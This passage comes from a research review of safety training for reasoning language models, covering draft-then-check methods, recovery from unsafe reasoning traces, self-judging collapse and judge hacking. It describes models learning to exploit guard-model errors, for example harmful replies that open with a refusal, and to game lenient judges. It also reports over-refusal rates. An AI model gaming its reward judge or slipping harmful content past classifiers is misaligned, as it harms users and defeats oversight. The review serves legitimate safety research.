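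Two large language models judged such replies on 153 self-harm prompts, nearly all of them disguised. They preferred the trained Llama model's reply to a flat refusal about 95% of the time, and to the filtered model's reply about 83% of the time. For the Qwen model, the figures were roughly 90% and 70%. The judges' criteria repeat much of the wording in the instructions for writing the training replies, such as telling users that they are not alone, so the models had been trained to produce close to what the criteria favour. The comparison also does not show how people in distress would respond.

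### The cost of a draft

Drafting and checking an answer makes the model slower on ordinary questions. On the MATH500 mathematics test, the Qwen model took 58 seconds before training and 77 after. On harmful requests, its time fell from 177 seconds to 46, because the original model often wrote very long answers once an attack had succeeded.

An adaptive variant, trained with 1,000 additional ordinary examples that have direct replies, skips the draft and check for normal questions. It took 62 seconds on MATH500. But whether it writes a draft now depends on how it classifies the prompt, and a well-disguised harmful request could affect that classification. On the PAIR prompts from GPT-4o-mini, the Llama model's share of safe answers fell from 89.8% to 85.6%.

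Training also lowered average accuracy on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, from 61.9% to 59.8% for Llama and from 78.0% to 75.5% for Qwen.

A summary can also leave out the harmful part. Cao and colleagues counted how often the fine-tuned Llama model's check passed a draft that Llama-Guard classified as harmful. This happened for 30 prompts (2.4%) across plain requests and three attacks. But the model gave 46 unsafe final answers in the same conditions, so at least 16 must have had another cause. A few may be refusals that the judge mislabelled. Others may have followed drafts that were too vague to look harmful, and the researchers show one such draft that they think even a human might have passed.

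The opposite problem is that the draft itself may be harmful. *Chain of Risk* (2026) calls it a "leak" when a model's answer refuses but its reasoning has already covered unsafe practical details. Tests that score only the final answer miss leaks, and Answer-Then-Check produces them by design. StrongREJECT's judge, which scores harmless text at 100 out of 100, gave the fine-tuned model's drafts an average of 62 on plain harmful requests and 78, 84 and 93 under three attacks. The drafts were most harmful for undisguised requests, which a model can usually recognise without a draft.

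Cao and colleagues reply that a provider can delete everything before the final answer. This works for a hosted service, but not when users can download the model and run it themselves. They also suggest training the model to write safe drafts.

### Rewarding safe drafts

In the reinforcement-learning version, the model receives instructions to follow the template, and the instructions add that the draft "should be safe". Training appears to have started from the original chat models and used only ReSA's prompts, not its written drafts and checks. For a harmful prompt with draft $d$ and final answer $y$, the reward is

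$$r = 0.45\,R(d) + 0.45\,R(y) + 0.1\,F,$$

where $R$ is 1 if Llama-Guard judges the text safe and 0 otherwise, and $F$ is 1 if the output follows the template. For harmless prompts near the borderline, the model also earns a reward for not refusing.

Suppose the model drafts a harmful answer, correctly finds it unsafe and declines, as the fine-tuned version learned to do. It earns only $0 + 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55$. If it instead drafts "I will explain that I can't help with this" and declines, it earns the full 1.0. Neither reward includes anything for the content of the check.

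As intended, training raised the drafts' average safety score from 79 to 99.5, so they are much less of a problem if users see them. *SAVeR$^2$* also aims for reasoning that is safe throughout, and reports that its training raised a small Qwen3 model's share of safe responses on WildJailbreak from 84% to 100%.

But the original argument for drafting was that harm becomes visible in the draft. If the draft is nearly always harmless, the check will rarely find anything, and the model must have recognised the danger before or while writing the draft. At that point it has little besides the prompt to judge from, like a model with ordinary refusal training. The check may still catch an occasional harmful draft, but it can't explain most of the 99% safety rate.

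Researchers could test whether the check still works by replacing the model's safe drafts with harmful ones and seeing whether it declines. They could also apply the same reinforcement learning without a draft, which would show whether the template contributes anything.

The model's mistakes on harmless prompts suggest that it now relies more on how a prompt looks. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen model refused 0.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, down from 5.6% originally. But its refusals of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks rose from 0.8% to 11.2%, and the Llama model's rose from 0.8% to 4.0%. The fine-tuned versions, which still write candid drafts, refused 1.6% (Qwen) and 0.8% (Llama) of these prompts.

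## Recovering from unsafe reasoning before the answer is written

SInternal trains a model on checks of finished answers, and Answer-Then-Check has the model check a complete draft. By the time the answer or draft is complete, the model may have written several hundred words that lead towards complying, and anything it writes next, including a check, continues from them. Zhang and colleagues identify checking during the reasoning as an open question for SInternal. Three other methods use reinforcement learning to train models to recover partway through an unsafe reasoning trace.

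### How the start of a trace affects the answer

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models continue from the opening of another model's reasoning. They took the first 200 words that DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote for each StrongREJECT request. That model answered only 14% of the requests safely. Continuing from its openings reduced the 14-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers from 67.8% to 47.6%, and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 72.2% to 35.1%. Openings from the 32-billion-parameter model raised the 7-billion-parameter model's share from 35.9% to 63.6%.

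The same thing happened in mathematics, where weak openings lowered the largest model's MATH500 score from 89.8% to 82.8%. Models seem to carry on with whatever reasoning they are given, good or bad. (Some attackers exploit this by writing part of the trace themselves.)

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) also reports that holding the reasoning trace fixed makes the outcome vary much less, so models don't fully decide whether to refuse before they start reasoning. This qualifies the finding by Ri and colleagues that a probe on the first token can usually predict a refusal.

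The first word a model writes can strongly affect its safety, though. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek's distilled models with ordinary chat models from the same families, using directions in the activations associated with refusal. The refusal signal was fairly similar in both kinds of model while they read a harmful prompt, but it dropped sharply in the DeepSeek models at the first token they wrote. Most of the DeepSeek models' responses began with a word like "Okay", even when they ended in a refusal. Forcing the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to start with a single safety-related word cut the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 37.4% to 4.5%.

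An outside monitor can intervene slightly later. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) describes SafeThink, which scores the trace as the model writes it and inserts "Wait, think safely" if the score falls too low. On one test of jailbreaks against models that also read images, this cut the attacks' success rate against one model from 63.3% to 5.7%. Intervening in the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough. But SafeThink needs the monitor whenever someone uses the model, while the three training methods aim to make the model recover without help.

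### Restarting from the model's own failures

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, train a model to recover from unsafe reasoning that it wrote itself. All six of them also worked on SInternal. Their training set has 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts, none of them disguised, and training works like this:

1. The model writes traces and answers for a batch of prompts.
2. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model from Alibaba, labels each token of a trace "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Each label is a judgement of the whole trace up to that token.
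3. If two tokens in a row get a label other than "safe", the trace counts as unsafe. The researchers cut it at the first flagged token and discard the rest.
4. The prompt and the remaining fragment go into a buffer with room for 256 fragments. When the buffer is full, new fragments replace the oldest ones.
5. The model restarts from a stored fragment and writes 16 different continuations, each with more reasoning and an answer.
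6. A second guard model reads the answers. For a harmful prompt, a safe answer earns 1 and an unsafe one earns 0. For a harmless prompt, the answer must be safe and must not be a refusal.

The training algorithm, DAPO, compares the 16 continuations with each other. If $r_i$ is the reward for continuation $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards, the continuation's advantage is

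$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

Suppose four of the 16 continuations end safely. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each safe continuation has an advantage of about 1.7 and each unsafe one about −0.6. Training makes the four safe continuations more probable and the others less probable. If all 16 get the same reward, the algorithm skips them because there is nothing to compare.

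These updates apply only to the new text, so the model practises what to write after an unsafe passage without learning to write the passage itself. The reward doesn't depend on how the model recovers. For example, a continuation that carefully reconsiders the request gets the same reward as one that abruptly refuses.

The buffer keeps the fragments recent. Each training step takes its 64 starting points from the buffer first and uses ordinary prompts only when the buffer is empty, so a full buffer lasts about four steps. Continuations from stored fragments never go back into the buffer, so the model should usually restart from a fragment it wrote only a few steps earlier.

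This matters because the model's mistakes change during training. Early on, it might plan a harmful answer. Later, it might express concern about the request and then decide that the user is probably a student. In one published example, the prompt presents a question about deceiving a breathalyser as a puzzle, and the trained model reasons that the user is probably a student, much as in self-jailbreaking. It then notes that the information could be misused and refuses. A model that had practised only on its earliest mistakes might never have learned to recover from this one.

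### Fixed flawed openings

RECAP, the method of Peng and colleagues, also restarts a model from bad reasoning, but another model writes all of that reasoning before training begins. For harmful prompts, the researchers sampled five traces from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and kept one that Llama-Guard judged unsafe, or the least safe one if it judged none unsafe. For harmless prompts, they used an overcautious version of the same model to produce reasoning that argued for refusal. For half of the safety prompts, the model being trained starts from 500 words of this reasoning; for the other half, it starts from scratch. As in Self-ReSET, the reward depends on the final answer, and the model is trained only on the text it wrote itself.

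RECAP made models safer even when their reasoning wasn't started for them at test time. Compared with DAPO alone on the same prompts, it raised the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's share of safe answers from 72.9% to 88.8% on WildJailbreak and from 68.9% to 86.8% on Fortress. It also raised the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model answered helpfully from 78.0% to 91.9%. Backtracking, an older method that trains a model to write a reset marker and start again, did worse than RECAP, with 74.0% on WildJailbreak and 75.0% on XSTest.

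Peng and colleagues varied the openings to see what made them work:

- Safety was highest when an intermediate share of the harmful prompts had openings. When all of them did, the model got no practice at starting safely by itself.
- Longer openings helped up to 500 words, but at 700 words the model became both less safe and less helpful.
- Safe openings did worse than none at all. The model could earn its reward by carrying on with good reasoning, so it never had to correct anything.

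Self-ReSET partly avoids the first problem because a model that writes fewer unsafe traces fills the buffer more slowly and so trains more on ordinary prompts.

### Comparing fixed and current failures

The Self-ReSET study compared the two methods on three models. The table shows the percentage of safe answers, with Llama-Guard as the judge.

| Model | Test | Before | DAPO alone | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
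|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | WildJailbreak | 48.1 | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Fortress | 49.6 | 66.4 | 69.5 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek 8B | WildJailbreak | 48.8 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek 8B | Fortress | 48.0 | 74.2 | 81.5 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | WildJailbreak | 56.0 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fortress | 48.9 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 77.2 |

Self-ReSET did best in every row, though it led RECAP by only 1.6 points on WildJailbreak with the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On Qwen3-8B, RECAP did no better than DAPO alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed openings, which cover only some of the ways a model can go wrong and often differ from what a stronger model would write.

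RECAP's own results fit this explanation poorly. When Peng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with openings from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, 90.7% of the Qwen3 model's answers on WildJailbreak were safe, compared with 80.7% after training with DAPO alone. Openings from a small Llama model worked almost as well, at 89.9%. So a Qwen3 model can learn a good deal from another model's flawed reasoning.

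The reward may account for some of the gap. RECAP's code wasn't available when the Self-ReSET team ran its comparison, so the team wrote its own version and gave it Self-ReSET's reward of 0 or 1. RECAP normally uses a graded safety score, and when Peng and colleagues switched to a 0-or-1 reward, its lead over DAPO on WildJailbreak shrank from about 16 points to 9.

The comparison is cleanest for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The team used this model to write RECAP's openings, so for this model alone, RECAP also trained on the model's own reasoning, as it was before training. Self-ReSET still led by 16 points on WildJailbreak and 13 on Fortress, so which model wrote the reasoning can't explain the lead. The lead could come from Self-ReSET's use of more recent fragments, or from its cutting each trace where it first becomes unsafe, whereas RECAP cuts at a fixed length. Running Self-ReSET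 with fragments collected only once, before training, would separate these two explanations.

### Measuring recovery

Higher safety scores alone don't show that a model recovers from unsafe reasoning, because it may write less of it. The Self-ReSET paper therefore took reasoning traces on WildJailbreak and Fortress that Qwen3Guard-Stream had flagged as unsafe, and measured the share that still led to safe answers. For all three models, this recovery rate was substantially higher with Self-ReSET than with DAPO, RECAP or no further training.

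However, the recovery rate depends on the guard model being right. The team tested the guard on 2,935 trace fragments from WildJailbreak, using GPT-4o's labels as ground truth. It missed 904 of the unsafe fragments (about 35%) and wrongly flagged 104 safe ones. The researchers conclude that it rarely raises false alarms, because 94.2% of the fragments it flagged were unsafe. But these figures imply that only about 340 of the fragments were safe, so the guard wrongly flagged about 30% of the safe fragments.

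The guard's precision was high because nearly nine in ten of the fragments were unsafe. A well-trained model writes mostly safe traces, so a larger share of the flags will be false alarms, and a false alarm followed by a safe answer counts as a recovery. If only 10% of a model's traces were unsafe and the guard made errors at the same rates, about four in five flagged traces would actually be safe. Some of Self-ReSET's higher recovery rate could come from these false alarms.

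Another test avoids the problem by giving every version of a model the same unsafe openings. The researchers took unsafe traces from WildJailbreak, cut them at different lengths and had the models continue them. The openings probably came from the untrained models, because the published percentages fit sets of 131, 123 and 106 traces for the three models, close to the number of WildJailbreak prompts that each untrained model had answered unsafely. The table shows the percentage of safe answers by length of opening.

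| Model | Training | 50 tokens | 250 tokens | 750 tokens | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | DAPO alone | 31.3 | 17.6 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B | RECAP | 38.9 | 21.4 | 17.6 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Self-ReSET | 74.8 | 55.0 | 44.3 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeek 8B | DAPO alone | 52.8 | 35.8 | 26.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek 8B | RECAP | 72.4 | 56.9 | 43.1 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek 8B | Self-ReSET | 82.1 | 76.4 | 62.6 | 63.4 |
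| Qwen3-8B | DAPO alone | 56.6 | 48.1 | 44.3 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | RECAP | 60.4 | 45.3 | 39.6 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-ReSET | 87.7 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 81.1 |

The untrained models answered safely at most 18% of the time. Self-ReSET had the highest share of safe answers at every length of unsafe opening, which is much stronger evidence of recovery than the flagged traces provide. The researchers describe its recovery as stable across lengths. That is true of Qwen3-8B, but the 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers fell by almost half between the shortest and longest openings. Longer unsafe passages are evidently harder to recover from, which is a reason for models to turn back early.

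### Rewarding unsafe reasoning and a safe answer

Self-ReSET and RECAP treat unsafe reasoning as a mistake, but Kim and Kumar (2026) encourage it in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. They argue that a model facing an ambiguous request should think through both the harmful and the innocent reading, much as it might try a wrong approach to a mathematics problem before finding the right one. A model that avoids the harmful reading may refuse just because the topic sounds dangerous.

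In an initial test, four open reasoning models responded to 1,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. Most traces stayed safe throughout. When a trace became harmful, the answer tended to be more harmful too, so the models rarely explored a harmful idea and then returned to safety.

Kim and Kumar's method gives the trace $z$ and the answer $y$ opposite rewards. OpenAI's Moderation API scores text for several kinds of harm, and $M$ is the highest of these scores. For harmful prompts, the rewards are

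$$r_h(z) = \min\big(M(z),\, 0.3\big), \qquad r_s(y) = 1 - M(y).$$

For harmful prompts, the reward increases with the harmfulness of the reasoning trace, up to a cap of 0.3, and with the safety of the answer. Harmless prompts use an ordinary helpfulness reward.

With the two rewards added together, answers soon became about as safe as they could get, but the traces kept getting more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and helpfulness fell. The researchers then left out responses whose answers already had the maximum safety score. This made the traces less harmful, because safe answers usually follow safe reasoning and the model was now learning mainly from differences in answer safety.

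Adding the answer and trace rewards together obscures which part of a response was rewarded. Suppose two responses have equally safe answers, with $r_s = 1$, but one trace scores 0.3 and the other 0.1. The totals are 1.3 and 1.1, so training reinforces the first answer over the second although it is no safer. Kim and Kumar's final version compares traces only with other traces and answers only with other answers. The two answers then get equal credit, however harmful their traces are. Training also skips any response whose answer is exactly as safe as the average for its prompt.

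They used this version to train SEAR-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. To evaluate it, they combined its safety $s$ under two automated attacks, PAIR and GCG, with its rate of compliance $c$ on three sets of harmless prompts that look harmful, including XSTest:

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2 + c^2}{2}}.$$

SEAR-1.5B scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 for the summed rewards and 0.892 for a reward on the answer alone. The summed rewards therefore gave about half of the improvement over the answer-only reward, despite their problems in training. TARS-7B, a larger model that Kim and Kumar had helped develop earlier, scored 0.909. They report that SEAR was also more robust to the attacks than TARS-7B.

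The combined score favors models with uneven safety and compliance rates. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, and one with perfect safety and 84% compliance would narrowly beat one with 92% on both. A gain of 0.038 is therefore hard to interpret without the separate safety and compliance rates.

Kim and Kumar also tried to teach the same pattern by supervised fine-tuning. A model with its refusals removed wrote the harmful start of each trace, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the return to safe reasoning. This model did worse than SEAR, especially against jailbreaks. As with RECAP and Self-ReSET, training a model to practise recovery seems to work better than training it to copy recoveries written by other models.

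### Recognising danger or turning back by habit

A model might turn back from unsafe reasoning because it detects that the reasoning is unsafe, or because it has learned a habit of writing "But wait" and refusing after certain kinds of text. Both produce safe answers in familiar cases. But the habit would probably fail on unsafe reasoning that looks unlike the training examples, and it would cause refusals when harmless reasoning sounds alarming.

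SafeToken, a method from Yang and colleagues, adds an automatic cue, a single learned token placed just before the model starts to write, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. On the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it cut attack success on StrongREJECT from 37.3% to 2.2%, but attack success on WildJailbreak was still 23.2%, and over-refusal on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 11.6%. Self-ReSET's Qwen3-8B model, by contrast, answered 95.1% of WildJailbreak prompts safely and still complied with 96.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, down from 98.8% before training. These results make it unlikely that the model learned a crude habit, although XSTest's short questions may rarely lead to alarming reasoning.

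RECAP's training is more open to a shortcut because its openings are always wrong. They favour complying with harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, so a model could do well on those prompts by doing the opposite of what the opening favours. Testing the model with some correct openings too would show whether it does this.

There is some evidence that the RECAP model doesn't simply turn back as soon as the supplied opening ends. On StrongREJECT requests with harmful openings, only 31% of the first signs of reflection came in the first quarter of the model's own reasoning, and 12% came in the last quarter. On WildJailbreak, without supplied openings, the RECAP model reflected on 74.2% of prompts, compared with 43.9% for the model trained with DAPO alone. These counts don't show whether the model reflected in response to something unsafe, or whether the reflection changed the answer.

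SEAR's published example looks more like habit. Asked for help with blackmail, the model starts working through the plan. It then writes that this is illegal and that it should refuse, but goes back to planning the threats before finally refusing. The reward encourages this, since harmful reasoning earns credit even after the model has identified the problem. Kim and Kumar checked that SEAR's reasoning stays on topic. Gemini rated its relevance at 0.87 out of 1 on WildJailbreak, about the same as for the starting model, but relevant reasoning can still have no effect on the answer.

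A model can also recognise that it should turn back and still fail to do so, as in the refusal cliff that Yin and colleagues found just before the answer. *STAR-S* (2026) uses a hint that could help distinguish this failure from a failure of recognition. When the model doesn't recover from a flawed opening, it tries again with a hint that the request is harmful and that its reasoning so far may be flawed. A model that then refuses was able to turn back but hadn't recognised the need to, while one that still complies was failing for some other reason.

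Self-ReSET trains recovery much more directly than recognition. During training, Qwen3Guard-Stream finds the point where the reasoning becomes unsafe, and the model restarts from there. The model never has to find that point itself in training, but no guard marks it once the model is in use. Researchers could stop a trained model partway through a trace, ask whether its reasoning so far is safe, and compare its answer with what it does when allowed to continue. The 904 unsafe fragments that the guard missed would make a good test, because training would rarely have restarted the model from similar ones.

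## Reinforcement learning and the reliability of the safety judge

In the second stage of SInternal, after the model has learned to write safety checks, Zhang and colleagues train it with reinforcement learning on ordinary answers, without asking it for checks. A guard model scores the answers, so training makes the model more likely to write whatever the guard accepts, including harmful answers that the guard misclassifies as safe.

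### Eight answers per prompt

The training set combines the 3,915 safety prompts from the first stage with 3,000 mathematics problems, which are there to preserve reasoning ability. The model answers each prompt eight times. Qwen3Guard decides whether each answer is safe ($V_{\text{safe}}$) and whether it is a refusal ($V_{\text{refuse}}$), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The reward for a safety prompt is

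$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} V_{\text{safe}}(S, x, y) & \text{if } x \text{ is harmful,} \\ V_{\text{safe}}(S, x, y)\,\big(1 - V_{\text{refuse}}(x, y)\big) & \text{if } x \text{ is harmless.} \end{cases}$$

A polite refusal therefore earns 1 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a harmless one.

The algorithm is GRPO, on which Self-ReSET's DAPO is based. As before, an answer's advantage is $\hat A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/\sigma_r$, its reward minus the mean reward of the eight answers, divided by the standard deviation of their rewards. Suppose six answers to a harmful prompt are safe and two are unsafe. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each safe answer has an advantage of about +0.58 and each unsafe one about −1.73. If all eight answers are safe or all eight are unsafe, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

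This is one reason the starting model may matter. Suppose an untrained model answers some disguised request safely 1% of the time. A group of eight answers has about an 8% chance of containing a safe one, so the model will usually learn nothing from the group. If the first stage has raised the share of safe answers to 30%, about 94% of groups will contain both safe and unsafe answers.

That argument applies to any first stage that makes the model safer, including refusal training. Zhang and colleagues claim more specifically that a model which understands safety can interpret the rewards more consistently. GRPO does reinforce whatever reasoning came before a safe answer, so it could strengthen a habit of either thinking about consequences or reacting to suspicious words, depending on which the model already has. But they don't test their claim directly.

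### Results from four starting points

Zhang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on four versions of each model, one untrained and the others already trained with SafeChain, STAR-1 or SInternal. They used Llama-Guard to judge the final tests so that a model couldn't score well merely by exploiting Qwen3Guard's errors. The table shows attack success rates (%) before and after reinforcement learning.

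| Model | Starting point | Fortress | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Untrained | 39.0 → 21.4 | 56.0 → 12.4 |
| 7B | SafeChain | 46.6 → 25.2 | 44.0 → 16.8 |
| 7B | STAR-1 | 33.2 → 17.0 | 30.0 → 8.8 |
| 7B | SInternal | 22.6 → 11.0 | 21.6 → 3.2 |
| 8B | Untrained | 51.2 → 14.8 | 48.4 → 6.0 |
| 8B | SafeChain | 46.6 → 14.4 | 42.8 → 8.0 |
| 8B | STAR-1 | 26.2 → 4.8 | 18.4 → 0.8 |
| 8B | SInternal | 18.6 → 2.8 | 13.6 → 1.2 |
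| 14B | Untrained | 52.6 → 12.2 | 44.4 → 4.4 |
| 14B | SafeChain | 48.2 → 8.0 | 45.2 → 2.8 |
| 14B | STAR-1 | 28.2 → 7.8 | 18.4 → 3.6 |
| 14B | SInternal | 19.2 → 5.2 | 6.8 → 0.4 |

On both tests and at all three model sizes, reinforcement learning alone made the model safer than SInternal's first stage alone. Using both stages made it safer still.

SInternal's lead over STAR-1 shrank, however. On Fortress it fell from 9.0 points to 2.6 for the 14-billion-parameter model, which is a difference of 13 prompts out of 500. On WildJailbreak the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better from STAR-1, though only by one answer in 250. The 7-billion-parameter model kept a lead of about 6 points on both tests, which is too large to be an accident of which prompts the test contained. (Another training run could still change it.)

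At every model size, the four starting points ranked in the same order on Fortress before and after reinforcement learning. The simplest explanation is that models that are safer at the start remain safer at the end, whether or not they understand why an answer is harmful. A fairer test of Zhang and colleagues' claim would start reinforcement learning from a STAR-1 model and an SInternal model that were equally safe.

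The comparison removes one difference between the methods, since all the models apparently trained on the same prompts in the second stage, including those from WildJailbreak. SInternal still had more practice with them from its first stage.

### When the model's own verdict is the reward

An SInternal model can judge answers after its first stage, which raises the question of whether it still needs a separate guard. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested letting a model reward itself. The paper studied instruction following rather than safety, because a program can check whether an answer followed the instructions.

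Dash and colleagues turn each prompt into a checklist. If the user asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", the list has three items. The model answers, then judges its answer on each item, and the reward depends on the share of items it marks as satisfied. In the basic version of the method, the model's score on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps. The model had drifted towards marking every item as satisfied, which the researchers call always-yes collapse.

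They give two causes. A model tends to be overconfident about the very answers it finds easiest to write, so its errors as a judge coincide with its errors as a writer. The other cause lies in the objective. Let $\rho_\theta(x, y)$ be the score that the model gives to answer $y$. Its expected reward changes with its parameters as follows:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\rho_\theta(x, y) = \sum_y \rho_\theta\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta + \sum_y \pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta \rho_\theta.$$

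The left-hand sum makes well-scored answers more likely, while the right-hand sum makes the judge more lenient by raising the scores of answers the model already gives. With a separate judge, the right-hand sum is zero because the judge's parameters don't change.

An experiment supports this account. When a frozen copy of the starting model judged the answers, the IFEval score was 73.8% after 200 steps, almost unchanged from the start. A weak judge therefore explains why the model didn't improve, but not why it got much worse.

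The remedy has three parts. The model judges each item several times, which reduces noise. It also trains as a judge on examples with known labels, and on its own recent answers where its votes were clear. Finally, a penalty discourages "yes" votes on answers that failed the checklist overall. The combined objective is

$$J = J_{\text{gen}} + \lambda_v J_{\text{ver}} - \lambda_p J_{\text{part}},$$

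where $J_{\text{gen}}$ is the reward for answers, $J_{\text{ver}}$ the reward for correct judgements, and $J_{\text{part}}$ the rate of "yes" votes on the failed answers.

With labelled examples and a strong penalty, the IFEval score rose to 74.8%. A weaker penalty gave 75.6%, adding the model's recent answers gave 76.3%, and increasing the number of votes from three to eight gave 77.0%. These runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show whether the remedy would keep working for the 400 steps over which the basic version collapsed. Separate judges scored much higher, at 84.2% and 85.0% after 500 steps.

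The equivalent failure in safety training would be a model that labels all its answers safe. This might be harder to notice, because the measured reward would keep rising and no program can check for harm the way a program can count bullet points.

### Verdicts that follow an outside judge

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the model's verdict out of its reward. In the safety experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Meta continues a passage of web text, then writes a critique and a verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe". A separate 8-billion-parameter judge scores several continuations, and training makes the best one more likely and the worst one less likely. The model is also fine-tuned to reproduce the judge's critiques and verdicts.

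Within about 100 steps, the model's verdicts matched the outside judge's on about 89% of the preferred continuations. By then, more than 95% of those continuations were safe, so a model that always answered "Safe" would have matched the judge even more often. On a balanced validation set, which is a better test, the verdicts were about 86% accurate, compared with 50% for a constant verdict.

If the training examples are imbalanced enough, a model can also end up giving almost always the same verdict, even when verdicts earn no reward. As Tan and colleagues' model wrote safer text, both continuations in a pair were increasingly likely to be safe, so nearly all the training labels became "Safe". The model then called fewer than 10% of the balanced validation examples unsafe. They fixed this by training verdicts only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe continuation, much as SInternal does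 for harmful prompts.

They also used the model's verdicts to choose among eight continuations. Averaged over five tests, 95.6% of the continuations were safe, and choosing by these verdicts raised this to 98.2%. Choosing with GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger model that also graded the results, gave 99.4%. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, where there was more room to improve, the share of safe continuations rose from 66.1% to 87.5% for a version trained with half as many sampled continuations per passage.

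Tan and colleagues say that learning to judge also made the model's writing safer. Its most likely continuation was safe 94.6% of the time, compared with 91.1% for their earlier method without verdicts. But the earlier method also differed in training on other models' rewritten text. In an experiment that removed only the verdict training, 52.0% of continuations on XSTest's unsafe prompts were safe, compared with 50.0% when the verdict training was included. Verdict training seems to have helped this small model choose between continuations but not write safer ones, which counts against the main idea behind SInternal.

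The skill also does not necessarily carry over to new subjects. In a separate experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to judge its own mathematical solutions, but its verdicts on graduate-level science questions were correct only 51.8% of the time, about as often as a coin flip.

### Training against a judge that makes mistakes

A separate judge can't become more lenient during training, but the model being trained can learn to exploit the mistakes the judge already makes. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small models on school mathematics with GRPO. The judges were frozen language models that saw each solution but not the correct answer. When a 3-billion-parameter judge graded a half-billion-parameter model, the share of answers it accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge from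 another model family, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

The wrong answers that the judges accepted were often fluent solutions with one wrong step, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers before training were eventually fooled less (rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairings of judge and model). Directly rewarding correct answers improved the larger of the two trained models by about 5 points, so for that model the lack of progress came from the judges rather than the training recipe.

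Safety judges can fail in the same way. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that answers a fixed yes-or-no question with a probability instead of text. When asked whether responses were harmful, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 that humans had labelled harmful, and never confidently flagged a harmless one. The only confident errors a model in training could exploit are therefore harmful responses that Jev passes as harmless.

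The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with groups of eight responses. One version of the reward was $1 - p$, where $p$ is Jev's probability of harm. A binary version was 1 if $p$ was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They then used Qwen3Guard to look for harmful responses that Jev had confidently rated safe. The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 for two Llama runs with each reward, as percentages of responses to harmful prompts.

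| Reward | Harmful | Harmful but confidently passed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3 → 3.0 | 1.48 → 0.54 |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9 → 4.0 | 1.74 → 1.30 |
| Binary, run 1 | 17.1 → 16.5 | 2.41 → 3.93 |
| Binary, run 2 | 19.5 → 12.4 | 2.00 → 3.74 |

Training with the probability reward removed the harm that Jev could detect and, more slowly, much of the harm it couldn't. The amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 of these runs, including those on Qwen, though only seven of the falls were statistically significant. It rose significantly in both runs with the binary reward. The rise was concentrated in medical and mental-health prompts, which SInternal's written rules also handle badly.

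One likely reason is that the binary reward discards information. If Jev gives two responses harm probabilities of 0.4 and 0.05, both get a binary reward of 1, whereas the probability reward gives them 0.6 and 0.95. Under the binary reward, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts had eight identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward.

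An ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem. With the binary reward, attack success on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to about 16%, even as the responses that Jev wrongly passed became more common.

SInternal's second stage also uses a binary reward, which comes from Qwen3Guard. That guard may miss harmful responses that open with a refusal. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues used a different guard, WildGuard, as the reward, and confidently passed harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run, as judged by an OpenAI model. Most of the responses behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user wanted. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. If the OpenAI model was right that they were harmful, SInternal's reward would give full marks to harmful responses of the same kind.

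Using Llama-Guard for the final tests gives some protection against this, but less than it seems. Llama-Guard confidently passed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had missed. If their errors were independent, it would have passed about three.

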